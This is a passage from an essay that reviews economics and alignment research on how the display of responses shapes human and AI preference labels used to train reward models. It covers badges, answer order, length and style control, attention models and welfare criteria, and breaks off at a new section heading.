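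Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a gentler form of endorsement on people. In their largest experiment, with 124 players of the driving game, one group saw the points earned on each path beside it, and another saw a measure of how far each path fell short of the best play. Nobody told the players to use these numbers, but both groups' choices moved significantly toward the rule behind the number they saw.

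The numbers were correct, and the researchers had calculated them from rules the players had already learned, so it was sensible for the players to use them. Doing so also made the labels more useful. The researchers trained reward models on the labels and used each model's scores to steer the vehicle. At nearly every training set size, labels from players who had seen the numbers led to near-optimal driving more often than labels from players who hadn't.

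Moving choices toward a rule didn't always help, though. Players trained on the points rule followed it closely, but reward models trained on their labels led to comparatively poor driving. The researchers attribute this to the rule, because labels based only on points earned so far can leave the underlying rewards undetermined.

An AI-written critique or suggested label might help raters as the numbers did, by giving them correct information that would take effort to work out. Or it might replace their judgment, as the experimenter's opinion did. We can't tell from either experiment which is more likely when people judge text, because a chatbot's answer has no known score from which to calculate a correct hint, and the judges that followed the experimenter's opinion were AI models.

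### Do these choices fit the model?

None of these papers tests Cheung and Masatlioglu's axioms or the polynomials derived from them. Some of the results can still be evidence for or against the model, and PRIMEAPE comes closest to a test.

Suppose the frame is first position, which gives a response a boost. A judge who picks the second response in both orders then breaks the model's rule for a single rater. When a is first, the judge picks b, although only a has the boost. When b is first, the boost should make b even more attractive, but the judge switches to a. All twelve judges did this on some comparisons, from 1.1% of comparisons for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 7.5% for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

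That would refute the model for all twelve judges if they always gave the same answer to the same question. But Mikhailov and colleagues collected only one answer per judge in each order, so some of these cases may be chance. A judge that finds two responses about equally good might pick the one shown first 65% of the time, independently in each order. It would then pick the response shown first both times in 42% of such comparisons, and the response shown second both times in 12%. If about 35% of all comparisons were near-ties like this, these two outcomes would make up 15% and 4% of the total, close to the averages Mikhailov and colleagues found. Such a judge fits the population version of the model.

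GPT-5 favoured the second response on average over thousands of verdicts, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. GPT-5 therefore fails the requirement that the first response win at least half the time (counting a tie as half a win for each). We could make last position the frame so that GPT-5 passes, but then LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would fail.

So no single definition of the frame fits all these judges. The pooled labels of all twelve would still pass the test, because the judges that lean toward the first response outweigh GPT-5. This is the problem of frame-defiers again, and a reason to test each AI judge separately before combining them.

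The results on endorsement are much less informative. In Wu's experiment, the experimenter always praised the response that the judge had just rejected. Under the model, the judge may either keep its choice or switch to the praised response, so no answer could have counted against the model. In a real test, the experimenter would also need to praise the response that the judge had chosen, because the model could not explain a switch away from it.

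A better test may already be possible with the labels from the driving game, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have released. Take the pairs of paths on which the two rules disagree, so that path a earns more points and path b shows better play. The neutral question then favours neither path, the question about immediate outcomes favours a, and the question about decision-making favours b. These correspond to three of the four framed sets, and the model requires the share choosing a to satisfy

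p(a, {b}) ≤ p(a, ∅) ≤ p(a, {a}).

The researchers used the same pairs of paths in all three groups and assigned players to groups at random, as this test requires. They report how well each rule predicted the choices overall, but not these three shares. With nine players per group, the shares for any one pair would be very imprecise, but an average over all the pairs on which the rules disagree could still show a clear violation.

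## Can the model tell a changed preference from inattention or new information?

Labels that pass every test of frame-dependent random utility could have come from raters who value a response more when it has a badge. They could also have come from raters whose opinions never change but who read only the responses with badges, or from raters who take a badge as evidence that a response is good. The shares p(x, F) can be identical in all three cases.

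### A rater who reads only the highlighted responses

Suppose a rater has a fixed ranking of the responses. The rater reads only the highlighted responses, or all of them if none are highlighted, and picks the best one they read.

This rater satisfies the independence axiom, under which removing the frame from responses the rater didn't choose can't change the choice. Suppose the rater chooses x when the framed set is F. If F is empty, there is no frame to remove. If it isn't, x must be in F, because the rater reads only framed responses. If we remove the frame from some of the other responses, x is still framed, so the rater still reads only framed responses. These were all in F, where x was the best, so the rater chooses x again.

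Theorem 1 implies that some utilities and boosts explain this rater's choices. For example, if the ranking is a, b, c, the unframed utilities can be 3, 2 and 1, and every boost can be 10. Any highlighted response is then worth more than any unhighlighted one, so the rater chooses the best highlighted one. A population of such raters passes the test in Theorem 2 for the same reason, no matter how many labels the lab collects. The axioms concern only choices, and Cheung and Masatlioglu mention attention as one reason people respond differently to marketing.

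The two explanations lead to different conclusions about the ranking, though. Suppose b and c are highlighted and the rater picks b. If highlights change utility, we learn only that the rater prefers b to c when both are highlighted, and the rater might prefer c when neither is. If highlights only affect what the rater reads, the rater prefers b to c with or without them. Knowing that inattention was the cause would fill the gap that Proposition 1 leaves in a rater's ranking.

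We can partly check for this kind of inattention because, under it, highlighting both responses has the same effect as highlighting neither. In the running example, 60% of raters chose a when neither response had a badge and 40% when both did, so at least 20 raters in 100 must be doing something else. Between 20 and 40 in 100 choose exactly as a rater who skips unhighlighted responses would.

### Models of attention

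Other kinds of inattention are easier to detect. *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014) models a person who notices each option with some probability and picks the best one they notice. *Frame-based stochastic choice rule* (Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and Sonal, 2021) makes that probability depend on the option's frame, such as an advertisement or a type of packaging. The person chooses an option if its frame draws attention and the frames of all better options don't, so they never choose an option when a better one has the same frame.

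Suppose a rater prefers a to b, notices badges 90% of the time and notices plain responses 40% of the time, independently. These invented figures give the following choices:

| Badge on | Chooses a | Chooses b | Notices nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| a only | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| b only | 40% | 54% | 6% |
| both | 90% | 0% | 10% |

When response a gets a badge, response b's share rises from 0% to 4%. A rater who notices the plain style sees both responses when neither has a badge, and picks a. Once a has a badge, the rater occasionally misses the badge, sees only b, and picks it. The frame-dependent random utility model (FRUM) can't explain b's gain, because in that model a badge on a can only move raters toward a.

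Kovach and Suleymanov (2023), in *Reference Dependence and Random Attention*, study choices made with a reference option, such as a person's current job or a default pension plan. The person always considers the reference, along with a random selection of the other options, and picks the best of these by a ranking that doesn't depend on the reference. Choices reveal this ranking however the reference affects which other options the person considers. Anyone who chooses x over reference y must have considered both, so x ranks above y. If every possible selection has some chance of occurring, choices made with each option as the reference in turn reveal the whole ranking.

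We can apply this idea to order by assuming that raters always read the first response but only sometimes read the second. In the running example, 10% chose a when it came second and 30% chose b when it came second. These raters must have read both responses. If everyone is equally likely to read the second response, that chance is 40%, and 25% of raters prefer a. Goldin and Reck's consistency independence gave the same figure, and here it means that raters who prefer a are as likely to read the second response as raters who prefer b. The labels would be exactly the same if half of all raters preferred a, but those raters read the second response only 20% of the time while raters who prefer b read it 60% of the time.

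Kovach and Suleymanov's model has one fixed ranking, which makes it a poor explanation for AI judges. A judge that has a fixed ranking and always considers the response shown first can never pick the response shown second in both orders, but all twelve judges in PRIMEAPE sometimes did. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2021) lets both preferences and attention vary. Its test assumes that the distribution of preferences is stable, restricts how attention changes with the options on offer, and requires some variation in those options.

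### An experiment that made options harder to consider

To tell a changed preference from inattention, the model must restrict attention in some way. Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) prove in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* that if attention can vary freely from one menu to the next, a mix of preferences and inattention can explain any choices. They then test several more restrictive models in a large experiment.

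The participants were 2,135 Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who made 12,297 choices between lotteries. The menus covered every combination of five lotteries, and each menu also had a preselected default, always shown first, that paid 12 tokens for certain. Anyone moderately risk-averse should have preferred any of the lotteries to the default.

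People had to do arithmetic to find out what a lottery paid. The experiment displayed each prize as a string of two-digit additions and subtractions. The string had a length of five at high difficulty, three at medium and one at low. Everyone saw the same menu at all three levels. The default required no arithmetic.

The researchers compared random utility with three models of attention. In logit attention, the probability of considering a set D from menu A is

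η(D) / Σ η(C), summed over every set C contained in A,

where η is the attention that a set attracts, and the person takes the default if they consider nothing else. Independent attention is Manzini and Mariotti's model, in which the chance of considering one lottery doesn't depend on the others. In random categorisation, people consider whichever lotteries on the menu belong to a randomly drawn category.

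The p-values below come from the June 2019 version of the paper. A low value means the data would be unlikely if the model were true. The tests of the attention models also assume that people maximise expected utility.

| Model | Low difficulty | Medium | High | Same preferences at all three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random utility | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.90 | below 0.002 |
| Logit attention | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
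| Independent attention | 0.02 | fails with random utility | 0.27 | not reported |
| Random categorisation | 0.02 | fails with random utility | 0.42 | not reported |

At low and high difficulty, people's choices looked like those of ordinary utility maximisers. But Aguiar and colleagues found that no single distribution of preferences could explain choices at all three difficulty levels under random utility, though one could under logit attention. They estimate that inattention led 24% of people to a worse choice at high difficulty, 17% at medium and 4% at low.

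The researchers also rejected random utility after pooling the choices from all three levels, which is evidence against changing utilities too. If each level had its own population of utility maximisers, the pooled choices would come from a mixture of these populations, which is itself a population of utility maximisers. The pooled test is needed because the last column of the table tests random utility only with preferences held fixed, so it doesn't rule out that people dislike arithmetic and value every lottery less when the sums are longer. The published version, *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2023), again rejects random utility and doesn't reject logit attention.

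That is good evidence that inattention can be mistaken for preference, at least with lotteries. It doesn't establish that logit attention is the right model, since a false model can also pass a test. A lab also couldn't easily run the same analysis on its labels, because the method infers attention from how often people take the default, and a choice between two responses has no option that raters take only when they have considered nothing else.

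People chose a lottery more often when it came immediately after the default, and this order effect grew with the difficulty of the arithmetic. This finding is minor but may be more useful to labs. If order effects in preference labels also come from incomplete reading, they should be larger for long or technical responses. If raters simply liked whichever response came first, the effect wouldn't obviously depend on how hard the responses are to read.

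Other researchers have separated attention from utility using different data. Abaluck and Adams (2017), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, explain that earlier methods relied either on records of what people considered or on something known to affect only attention or only utility. They prove that, in a broad class of models, how demand responds to changes in the options can be enough to separate the two. Wei (2024), in *Random Attention Span*, uses the time people take to decide, so the options don't need to change. This might suit labeling, because an interface can easily record that time.

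A frame may also change both preference and attention. In the undated seminar *Attentional Foundations of Framing Effects*, Fehr describes experiments in which people chose between a gamble and a sure amount worded as either a gain or a loss. Eye-tracking showed that the wording changed where people looked, and a separate experiment confirmed that shifting attention changes choices. But the gain wording also changed the estimated utility function, making people more risk-averse. De Langis and colleagues collect similar data on raters through mouse-tracking, so a comparable analysis of preference labels may be feasible.

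### Frames that inform

FRUM can represent a rater's trust in a "fact-checked" badge as a boost, but it cannot record whether that trust was warranted.

Caplin and Martin (2011), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, add the missing information by distinguishing a person's action, such as picking the first item, from what the person gets. A layout specifies which item is in which position. In their theory, people may perceive the layout badly, but they have learned from experience what tends to follow from each action in each state of mind. The theory's test, called "no improving action switches", is that nobody could do better by consistently replacing one action with another. For example, someone who always picked the second item when they felt unsure shouldn't have been better off picking the first on all those occasions.

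This makes the frequency of each layout important. In the running example, a wins 70% of the time when first and 10% when second. Suppose raters see 400 displays, all with the same two responses:

| | a first in 200 of 400 | a first in 300 of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Picked first response, and it was a | 140 | 210 |
| Picked first response, and it was b | 180 | 90 |
| Picked second response, and it was a | 20 | 10 |
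| Picked second response, and it was b | 60 | 90 |

When the two orders are equally common, these choices make sense for someone who wants b. Picking the first response got them b 180 times, and switching to the second on those occasions would have got them b only 140 times. When they picked the second response, switching to the first would not have got them b more often either.

When a comes first three times out of four, the choices no longer make sense. Someone who wants b gets it on only 90 of the 300 occasions when they pick the first response, and would have got it on 210 of them by picking the second. Someone who wants a does badly whenever they pick the second response. FRUM accepts both columns because the shares are the same in each order and its test does not use how often each order occurs.

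Caplin and Martin can therefore separate two framing effects. A *layout effect* occurs when people choose differently on two screens in the same environment, for instance because they look at the top of a list first. An *information effect* occurs when people choose differently on the same screen in two environments, for instance because the first item is usually the best in one of them. In their experiment, people made many mistakes but always passed the test, and both effects appeared.

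To apply this to badges, a lab would need to record every display, how often each one occurs, and what raters chose when they saw it. It would also need at least two environments. For example, one group of raters might see badges placed at random, while another sees them on the more accurate response four times out of five. Any difference between the groups' choices on identical screens would be an information effect. If raters in the first group still followed the badges after learning that they meant nothing, that would be a layout effect.

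Caplin and Martin assume that people have learned from experience how often each choice turns out well, but raters seldom find out whether they picked the better response. The test in my table also assumes that all raters want the same response, but we collect preference labels to find out whether they do.

Wording can also give people information. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) connects framing effects with information leakage, in which a speaker's choice of words suggests something the speaker doesn't state. A rater asked which answer is "less harmful" might reasonably infer that the lab considers both answers harmful.

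### Frames outside the model

Some frames make responses less attractive. An "AI-generated" tag, for example, might put raters off, which would require a negative boost. If the tag puts everyone off every response, we can define the frame as the absence of the tag, and the model works as before. If it attracts some raters and repels others, redefining the frame doesn't help. Allowing boosts of either sign would cover both groups but leave very little to test. With two responses, 14 of the 16 possible choice rules would fit, compared with six when boosts can't be negative.

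A frame can also make raters choose a response less often without lowering their opinion of it. Kovach and Suleymanov show that an option can lose support by becoming the reference if this draws attention to a better option. Suppose a rater prefers a to b and b to c. When c is preselected, the rater has a 10% chance of noticing a and an 80% chance of noticing b, so b wins 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. Because b is a technical answer, preselecting it makes the rater look for other technical answers, which raises the chance of noticing a to 60%, so b wins only 40% of the time.

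If the frame is first place, FRUM ignores the order of the remaining responses in a list with *more than two positions*. Four responses can be listed in 24 orders, but these give only four framed sets, so FRUM implies that rearranging the last three responses can't change how often any response is chosen. The lottery experiment suggests that this could easily be false, because the default always came first there and the next position still had an advantage. One remedy is to treat each response in each position as a separate version, which gives 16 versions for four responses, and to test whether a classical random utility model fits the choices among them.

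The boost from a frame may also depend on which other responses have it. A badge stands out when only one response has it, but may have no effect when several do. Suppose a rater prefers a to b and b to c, and follows a badge only when there is just one. With badges on b and c, the rater ignores both and chooses a. Removing c's badge makes the rater switch to b, which violates the axiom. With only two responses, this rater would look like an ordinary frame-follower, so detecting the violation requires at least three.

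### Length and formatting

Length and formatting are part of the response itself, so they can't be frames in this model, but people who evaluate AI systems often want to remove their influence. The best-known attempt is style control on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote for the better of two AI models' answers. The site ranks the models by Bradley–Terry score.

LMSYS (2024), in *Does style matter?*, the organisation behind the site at the time, introduced style control in August 2024 by adding four features to the regression: length, headers, bold text and lists. The log-odds that the left-hand answer wins become

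β(left model) − β(right model) + γ · Z,

where Z contains the differences in style between the two answers and γ contains their estimated effects. LMSYS measures each difference relative to the total. An answer of 520 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) is barely longer than one of 500 by this measure, whereas one of 40 is much longer than one of 20. The scores β then rank the models as if their answers had the same style.

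Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Controlling for all four moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

These coefficients depend on what else is in the regression. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times its value with length included, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Part of the length coefficient may also come from something left out of the regression, such as how much useful information an answer contains. LMSYS acknowledges this, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which could make an answer both longer and better.

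Randomised trials, which LMSYS said it planned, could show whether length itself wins votes, but not whether length is presentation. Some voters may want the detail in a longer answer, while others may not check the content and take length as a sign of effort. If both groups vote the same way, they produce the same length coefficient. Style control then makes the same correction for both, although for the first group it removes part of what they wanted.

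Economists face a similar choice when they decide what counts as a frame. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) distinguishes frames, which are irrelevant to a rational evaluation, from relevant attributes, such as a phone's screen size. In its model, people may notice some attributes and overlook others, so a rater who picks the longer answer might have noticed its length but missed its errors. The paper's method for detecting this uses choices made when only one attribute is relevant. Such choices are hard to arrange for text because nobody can judge an answer's accuracy without also seeing its length.

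Style control would work just as well mathematically if Z contained the number of factual errors in each answer. It would then rank models with the effect of accuracy removed, which nobody would want because we regard accuracy as part of a good answer. Someone who puts length into Z has decided that length is not part of a good answer.

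## Which of a rater's choices, if any, show what the rater values?

A "fact-checked" badge is harder to handle than length, because whether the badge should count depends on its accuracy, which the labels don't record.

Suppose a rater compares two answers, a and b, to a medical question. The rater chooses a when neither answer has a badge, and b when only b has one. These choices fit the utilities from the earlier example, where a is worth 5 without a badge and 6 with one, and b is worth 4 without one and 7 with one.

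To work out which answer serves this rater better, suppose the rater cares only about accuracy, and each utility is the rater's estimate, in tenths, of the chance that the answer is accurate. A badge raises the estimate for b from 40% to 70%, while a stays at 50%. Suppose also that the estimates without badges are correct. Whether the rater is right to switch then depends on how the lab placed the badges:

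| How the lab placed the badges | True chance that b, with its badge, is accurate | Better guide to b's worth | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a competent check | 70% | u + v | b |
| After a hasty check | 48% | neither, though u is closer | a |
| At random | 40% | u | a |

The rater's choices are the same in all three cases.

Cheung and Masatlioglu define u and v as whatever numbers reproduce the choices. They describe endorsements as cues that raise an option's perceived value when people think the cues are relevant to their preferences. The "unframed utility" u is the evaluation that the rater acts on when there is no badge. It need not be the rater's real opinion, although the name suggests that it is.

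### Counting only the choices that never conflict

Welfare economists face the same problem when they decide which of a person's conflicting choices to respect. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define welfare by the choices themselves, without asking which evaluation is real. In their terms, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available, however the options are displayed. They prove that this ranking has no cycles, and that any ranking that orders more pairs sometimes overrules a choice.

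If raters have frame-dependent utilities, we can picture each response as covering a range from u to u + v. In the earlier example, a covers 5 to 6, b covers 4 to 7, and c covers 1 to 3. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks x above y only if the whole of x's range lies above the whole of y's, because otherwise a badge on y alone could make the rater choose y. So a and b both rank above c, but neither ranks above the other, whether the badge is accurate or random. (The criterion also requires choices from smaller sets of responses, including some without a.)

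The criterion is therefore least useful for the raters whom the frame affects most. In the running example, it ranks the two responses for the 40 raters in 100 who choose consistently, but not for the other 60. Goldin and Reck's main complaint about the criterion is this missing ranking.

Bernheim and Rangel propose using outside evidence to discard some choices. They imagine someone who chooses x after hearing both options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, making the writing hard to read, they would go by the choice of x. More generally, they would discard any choice a person made while mistaken about what the options were.

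The random badge is an example of this. The rater thinks somebody has checked one of the answers, but nobody has. If the lab discards the labels from displays with badges, only the choice of a remains. The accurate badge is different, because Bernheim and Rangel count the information available to a person as part of what that person is choosing from. The rater rejected b when its quality was unknown and chose it when the badge showed that it had passed a check. These two choices don't conflict, and since b did pass the check, the lab should follow the choice made with the badge.

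To test whether a feature of the display should count, they imagine someone else choosing on the person's behalf. A car's colour matters just as much to its owner when someone else picks the car, but the time at which the owner would have chosen it no longer matters. An AI assistant trained on labels also chooses on behalf of its users, who typically get one answer with no badge. They still care whether that answer is accurate, but not where it appeared on a rater's screen.

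Bernheim and Rangel reject asking people which of two conflicting choices they stand by, because the reply is just one more choice and could conflict with the reply to a further question about which reply to trust. They do accept a person's statement that they misunderstood something as a reason to discard a choice. A lab could therefore discard a choice if the rater said "I thought a doctor had checked it", but not if the rater said only "I prefer my second choice".

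In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira contrasts the view that only choices unaffected by context are a reliable guide to welfare with the view that only choices made after rational deliberation are. Deliberation could break the tie between a and b, but it doesn't protect the rater from a false badge. A rater who thinks carefully and reasonably decides to trust the lab can still choose the worse answer if the badges are random.

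### Working back from a model of the decision

In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2012) assume that a person has one underlying ranking, which reflects their welfare, and that irrelevant details distort it. The researcher proposes a theory of the distortion and then looks for rankings that could have produced the observed choices.

One of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, in which a website highlights some options, is essentially Cheung and Masatlioglu's model for a single rater. If a person picks x over y when x isn't highlighted, x must be higher in the underlying ranking, because highlighting didn't help it. If x is highlighted and y isn't, we can't tell from a choice of x which one ranks higher. Under this model, our rater's choice of a without badges therefore shows that the rater ranks a higher. That conclusion is correct if the badges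 are random but wrong if they follow a competent check, because the model treats every highlight as a distortion. Salant and Rubinstein's definition of a frame excludes accurate badges, so the mistake would be applying the model to them.

A theory of how raters choose can settle conflicts that Bernheim and Rangel leave open. Suppose a rater always reads a before b, but chooses b on Monday and a on Friday. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's models, people take the first option that is good enough, or the best one if none is. Under this model, the rater must prefer b, because on Monday they passed over a as not good enough and chose b. On Friday they had lower standards and stopped at a.

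Such a theory can even imply that consistent choices are mistaken. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who ranks four options from best to worst as c, b, a, d on one occasion and as d, b, a, c on another. Option b is above a both times. Suppose that whenever this person mistakenly reverses two options, they also reverse the order of everything in between. The only underlying rankings that fit are c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c, which both put a above b. If the true ranking is c, a, b, d, the first report swaps a and b, and the second reverses the whole ranking. The example is contrived, but it shows that trusting consistent choices also requires an assumption about how people make mistakes.

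Manzini and Mariotti also infer welfare from a model of the decision, but in theirs people first narrow the options and then choose the best of what remains. Suppose our rater always reads a, but reads b only when it has a badge. Without badges, the rater picks a. When b has a badge, the rater reads both and picks b, so this rater ranks b above a, the opposite of what the highlighting model implies. The conclusion holds even if the lab placed the badges at random, because the badge's only effect was to make the rater read b.

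Both models fit this rater's choices on all four displays. This is an example of Goldin and Reck's general objection to model-based welfare analysis, that the answer often depends on which of several hard-to-distinguish models the researcher picks. The labels can't show which model is right here, but a record of what the rater read could.

### Is there a ranking underneath?

These models assume an underlying ranking to find. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject that assumption, objecting to the idea that each person contains a rational agent whose true preferences would emerge if we removed the effects of psychological error. In their view, someone who reasoned perfectly could still want different things in different settings.

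How much this matters depends on the frame. A "fact-checked" badge implies that someone checked the answer, and a rater can be wrong to believe that. A rater who learns that the lab placed the badges at random has a reason to ignore them, whether or not that rater ever had a frame-free ranking. But a rater who reads two good answers carefully and still leans toward the one shown first may have no false belief to correct, because position makes no claim about the answer. It is then hard to see why u should be the rater's own evaluation any more than u + v is.

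Bernheim and Rangel can reply that their criterion uses only choices and doesn't need an underlying ranking, although it then leaves many pairs unranked. Rubinstein and Salant can reply that some choices would refute their theories. But passing a test of this kind doesn't prove that an underlying ranking exists, and our rater, who passes the test for the highlighting model, might not have one.

A more practical reply is that a lab can choose a standard, such as what raters pick once they know how the lab placed the badges, and train on those choices without claiming that the raters had these preferences all along. This works well for badges but helps little with answer order, since there is nothing comparable to tell the rater. Sugden's own alternative is to judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, without ranking the things people choose. That might favour offering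 users several answers, but it would not provide the scores a reward model needs.

### Separating goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result about this problem. They divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. A reward function R represents what the person wants, and a planner p turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's errors and biases. Together they produce a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

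p(R) = π.

We can observe only the policy π. Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner maps R to π. The proof uses a planner that ignores R and always outputs π. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any goals, if we assume the right errors.

A similar construction works for frame-dependent utility. Choose any number g(x) as the rater's goal for each response x. Define the error as u(x) − g(x) when x is unframed and u(x) + v(x) − g(x) when it is framed. The goal and the error then always add up to the utility that the rater acts on, so the choices on every display stay the same. Here are three possibilities for our rater:

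| What we take as the goal | Goal for a | Goal for b | Error on a: no badge, badge | Error on b: no badge, badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 5 | 4 | 0, +1 | 0, +3 |
| u + v | 6 | 7 | −1, 0 | −3, 0 |
| arbitrary numbers | 0 | 10 | +5, +6 | −6, −3 |

The rater's choices fit three goals equally well. If the goal is u, the rater prefers a and overrates answers with badges. If the goal is u + v, the rater prefers b and underrates answers without badges. Under the arbitrary goal, b is far better than a.

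Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the goals and errors. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and acts by rote, or wants exactly what they do at each moment and never errs. And for any sensible explanation, there is another that is about as simple but reverses all the goals. For our rater, we would put a minus sign in front of every utility and assume that the rater always picks the option with the lowest utility. Without badges, a is then worth −5 and b −4, so the rater picks a. With a badge on b, b falls to −7 and the rater picks b.

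The result assumes a reasonable programming language, meaning one in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include detailed human judgments about what counts as a bias.

More labels can't help, because the theorem already assumes that we know what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about goals or errors that observation alone can't supply. One such assumption in Cheung and Masatlioglu's model, that raters pick the response with the highest utility, rules out the reversed goals but leaves open whether raters value u or u + v. Rubinstein and Salant's highlighting model settles that question by assuming that highlights distort choices.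 Goldin and Reck's consistency principle is another normative assumption. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the theorem by making no claim about goals, but their conclusion about the badge depends on deciding when a rater was mistaken.

For badges, the lab can combine the modest assumption that raters want accurate answers with its knowledge of how it placed the badges. Together, these favour u + v as the measure of what raters value if the badges were based on a competent check, and u if they were placed at random. The lab has no equivalent fact to use for order.

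*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a broader assumption, called resource rationality, that many apparent errors come from making sensible use of limited time and attention. Under this assumption, it is implausible that a rater carefully identifies the best answer and then picks the worst, and choices made after longer thought deserve more weight. If most badges a rater has seen were accurate, trusting a badge is a sensible shortcut for someone in a hurry, so following a random one looks like an understandable mistake.

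Armstrong and Mindermann considered a version of this idea that explains biases as good strategies for an ancestral environment. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution. The objection is weaker if a rater learned to trust badges in ordinary life, but the lab still has to assume something about what the rater was trying to achieve.

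People routinely distinguish each other's goals from their errors, and they often agree about which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share some normative assumptions, but they also cite evidence that the agreement is limited. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A lab that decides which labels are mistakes therefore relies partly on its own staff's judgment.

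### Answers without opinions

Some raters may have no evaluation for a model to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues support this point with two older lines of research. In 1964 Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, many of their answers were essentially random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often don't have a complete ranking, so they construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. One sign is that people sometimes choose A over B but rate B higher on a numerical scale.

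A constructed preference can still show what a rater values. One rater in the PRISM dataset scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A rater could reasonably notice either quality, so both scores may reflect something the rater cares about. Very different scores for a routine greeting couldn't be explained this way.

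Three invented groups of raters illustrate why, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, random utility models don't separate weak preferences from non-attitudes:

| Group | Choose a | Would give the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters always prefer a, and the rest always prefer b | 75% | 100% |
| Half always prefer a, and half have no opinion and pick at random | 75% | 75% |
| Everyone leans toward a and picks it three times out of four | 75% | 62.5% |

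A random utility model fits all three groups, because it can represent a random pick as a ranking that varies from one occasion to the next. Asking each rater twice would tell these groups apart, but it would not distinguish a rater with no opinion from one who has thought about both answers and finds them equally good, since either rater may pick at random.

A rater with no opinion might pick whichever answer has a badge. Cheung and Masatlioglu's model doesn't allow ties, so it has to represent this rater as having a definite preference between the two answers, and the badge as giving a boost large enough to outweigh that preference.

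The standard reply is that a 75% share still reflects a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations. Purely random answers shrink the difference between two scores, but with enough labels they don't change which score is higher.

The reply is weaker when the choice depends on the display, because the 75% then depends on how often each display occurs, as the pooled share did in the running example. Bernheim and Rangel make the same objection to following whichever choice a person makes more often. They argue that there is no neutral way to count situations, and that people may choose best in a rare one. If a lab checks only a few answers but checks them well, its few labels with badges may be its most reliable.

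### Preferences and values

Suppose two raters choose answer b over answer a every time, on every display. One likes b because it is accurate, and the other because it is short. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks b above a for both. But if the next pair consists of a long, accurate answer and a short, wrong one, the raters will probably disagree.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that preferences adequately represent values, partly because a preference ranks one option above another without showing why. They call preference a "thin" concept for this reason. Values such as honesty and helpfulness are "thick" concepts, which describe something as well as evaluating it. In their account, people construct preferences from values and other reasons, so a model that learns only the preferences may generalise to new cases in ways that people wouldn't endorse.

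One could reply that the new pair would reveal how the two raters differ. With enough varied pairs, a reward model could learn how much accuracy and brevity each contribute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in this approach but think it falls short. Helpfulness, for instance, isn't a feature one can observe directly in an answer, because a rater has to work out what the user was trying to do and whether the answer helped.

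They also object that a single score assumes people can always trade one value off against another. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country while facing a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher income in one should decide the choice, but the person may still prefer neither.

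A rater who is torn between a blunt answer and a kind one still has to pick. If the rater picks one because of a badge, the resulting labels look exactly like those of a rater whom the badge misled. Neither u nor u + v correctly describes the torn rater, because both rank the two answers and the rater does not.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling decisions in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, combines the evaluations where possible, and then decides. A badge could affect any of these steps. It might change the rater's estimate of how accurate b is, make accuracy seem more important than kindness, or serve as a shortcut when the rater can't decide. The boost v combines all these effects into one number, although an accurate badge clearly justifies only the change in the estimate.

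More broadly, they propose aligning AI systems with standards that suit a system's role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected can agree on. For labels, this would mean asking raters whether an answer meets a stated standard instead of which answer they prefer. A rater could then judge b more accurate and still like a better. A badge could also sway a judgment of accuracy, perhaps even more easily than a preference, but the lab could check that judgment against the facts without first settling what the rater really wants.

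## How should labels be collected and modelled to separate preference from presentation?

Most labs will probably keep asking raters which response they prefer, however strong the case is for asking about standards instead. These labs have to decide which displays to show, what to record about each one, and how much to spend on measuring how the display affected the labels.

### What a reward model learns if nobody records the display

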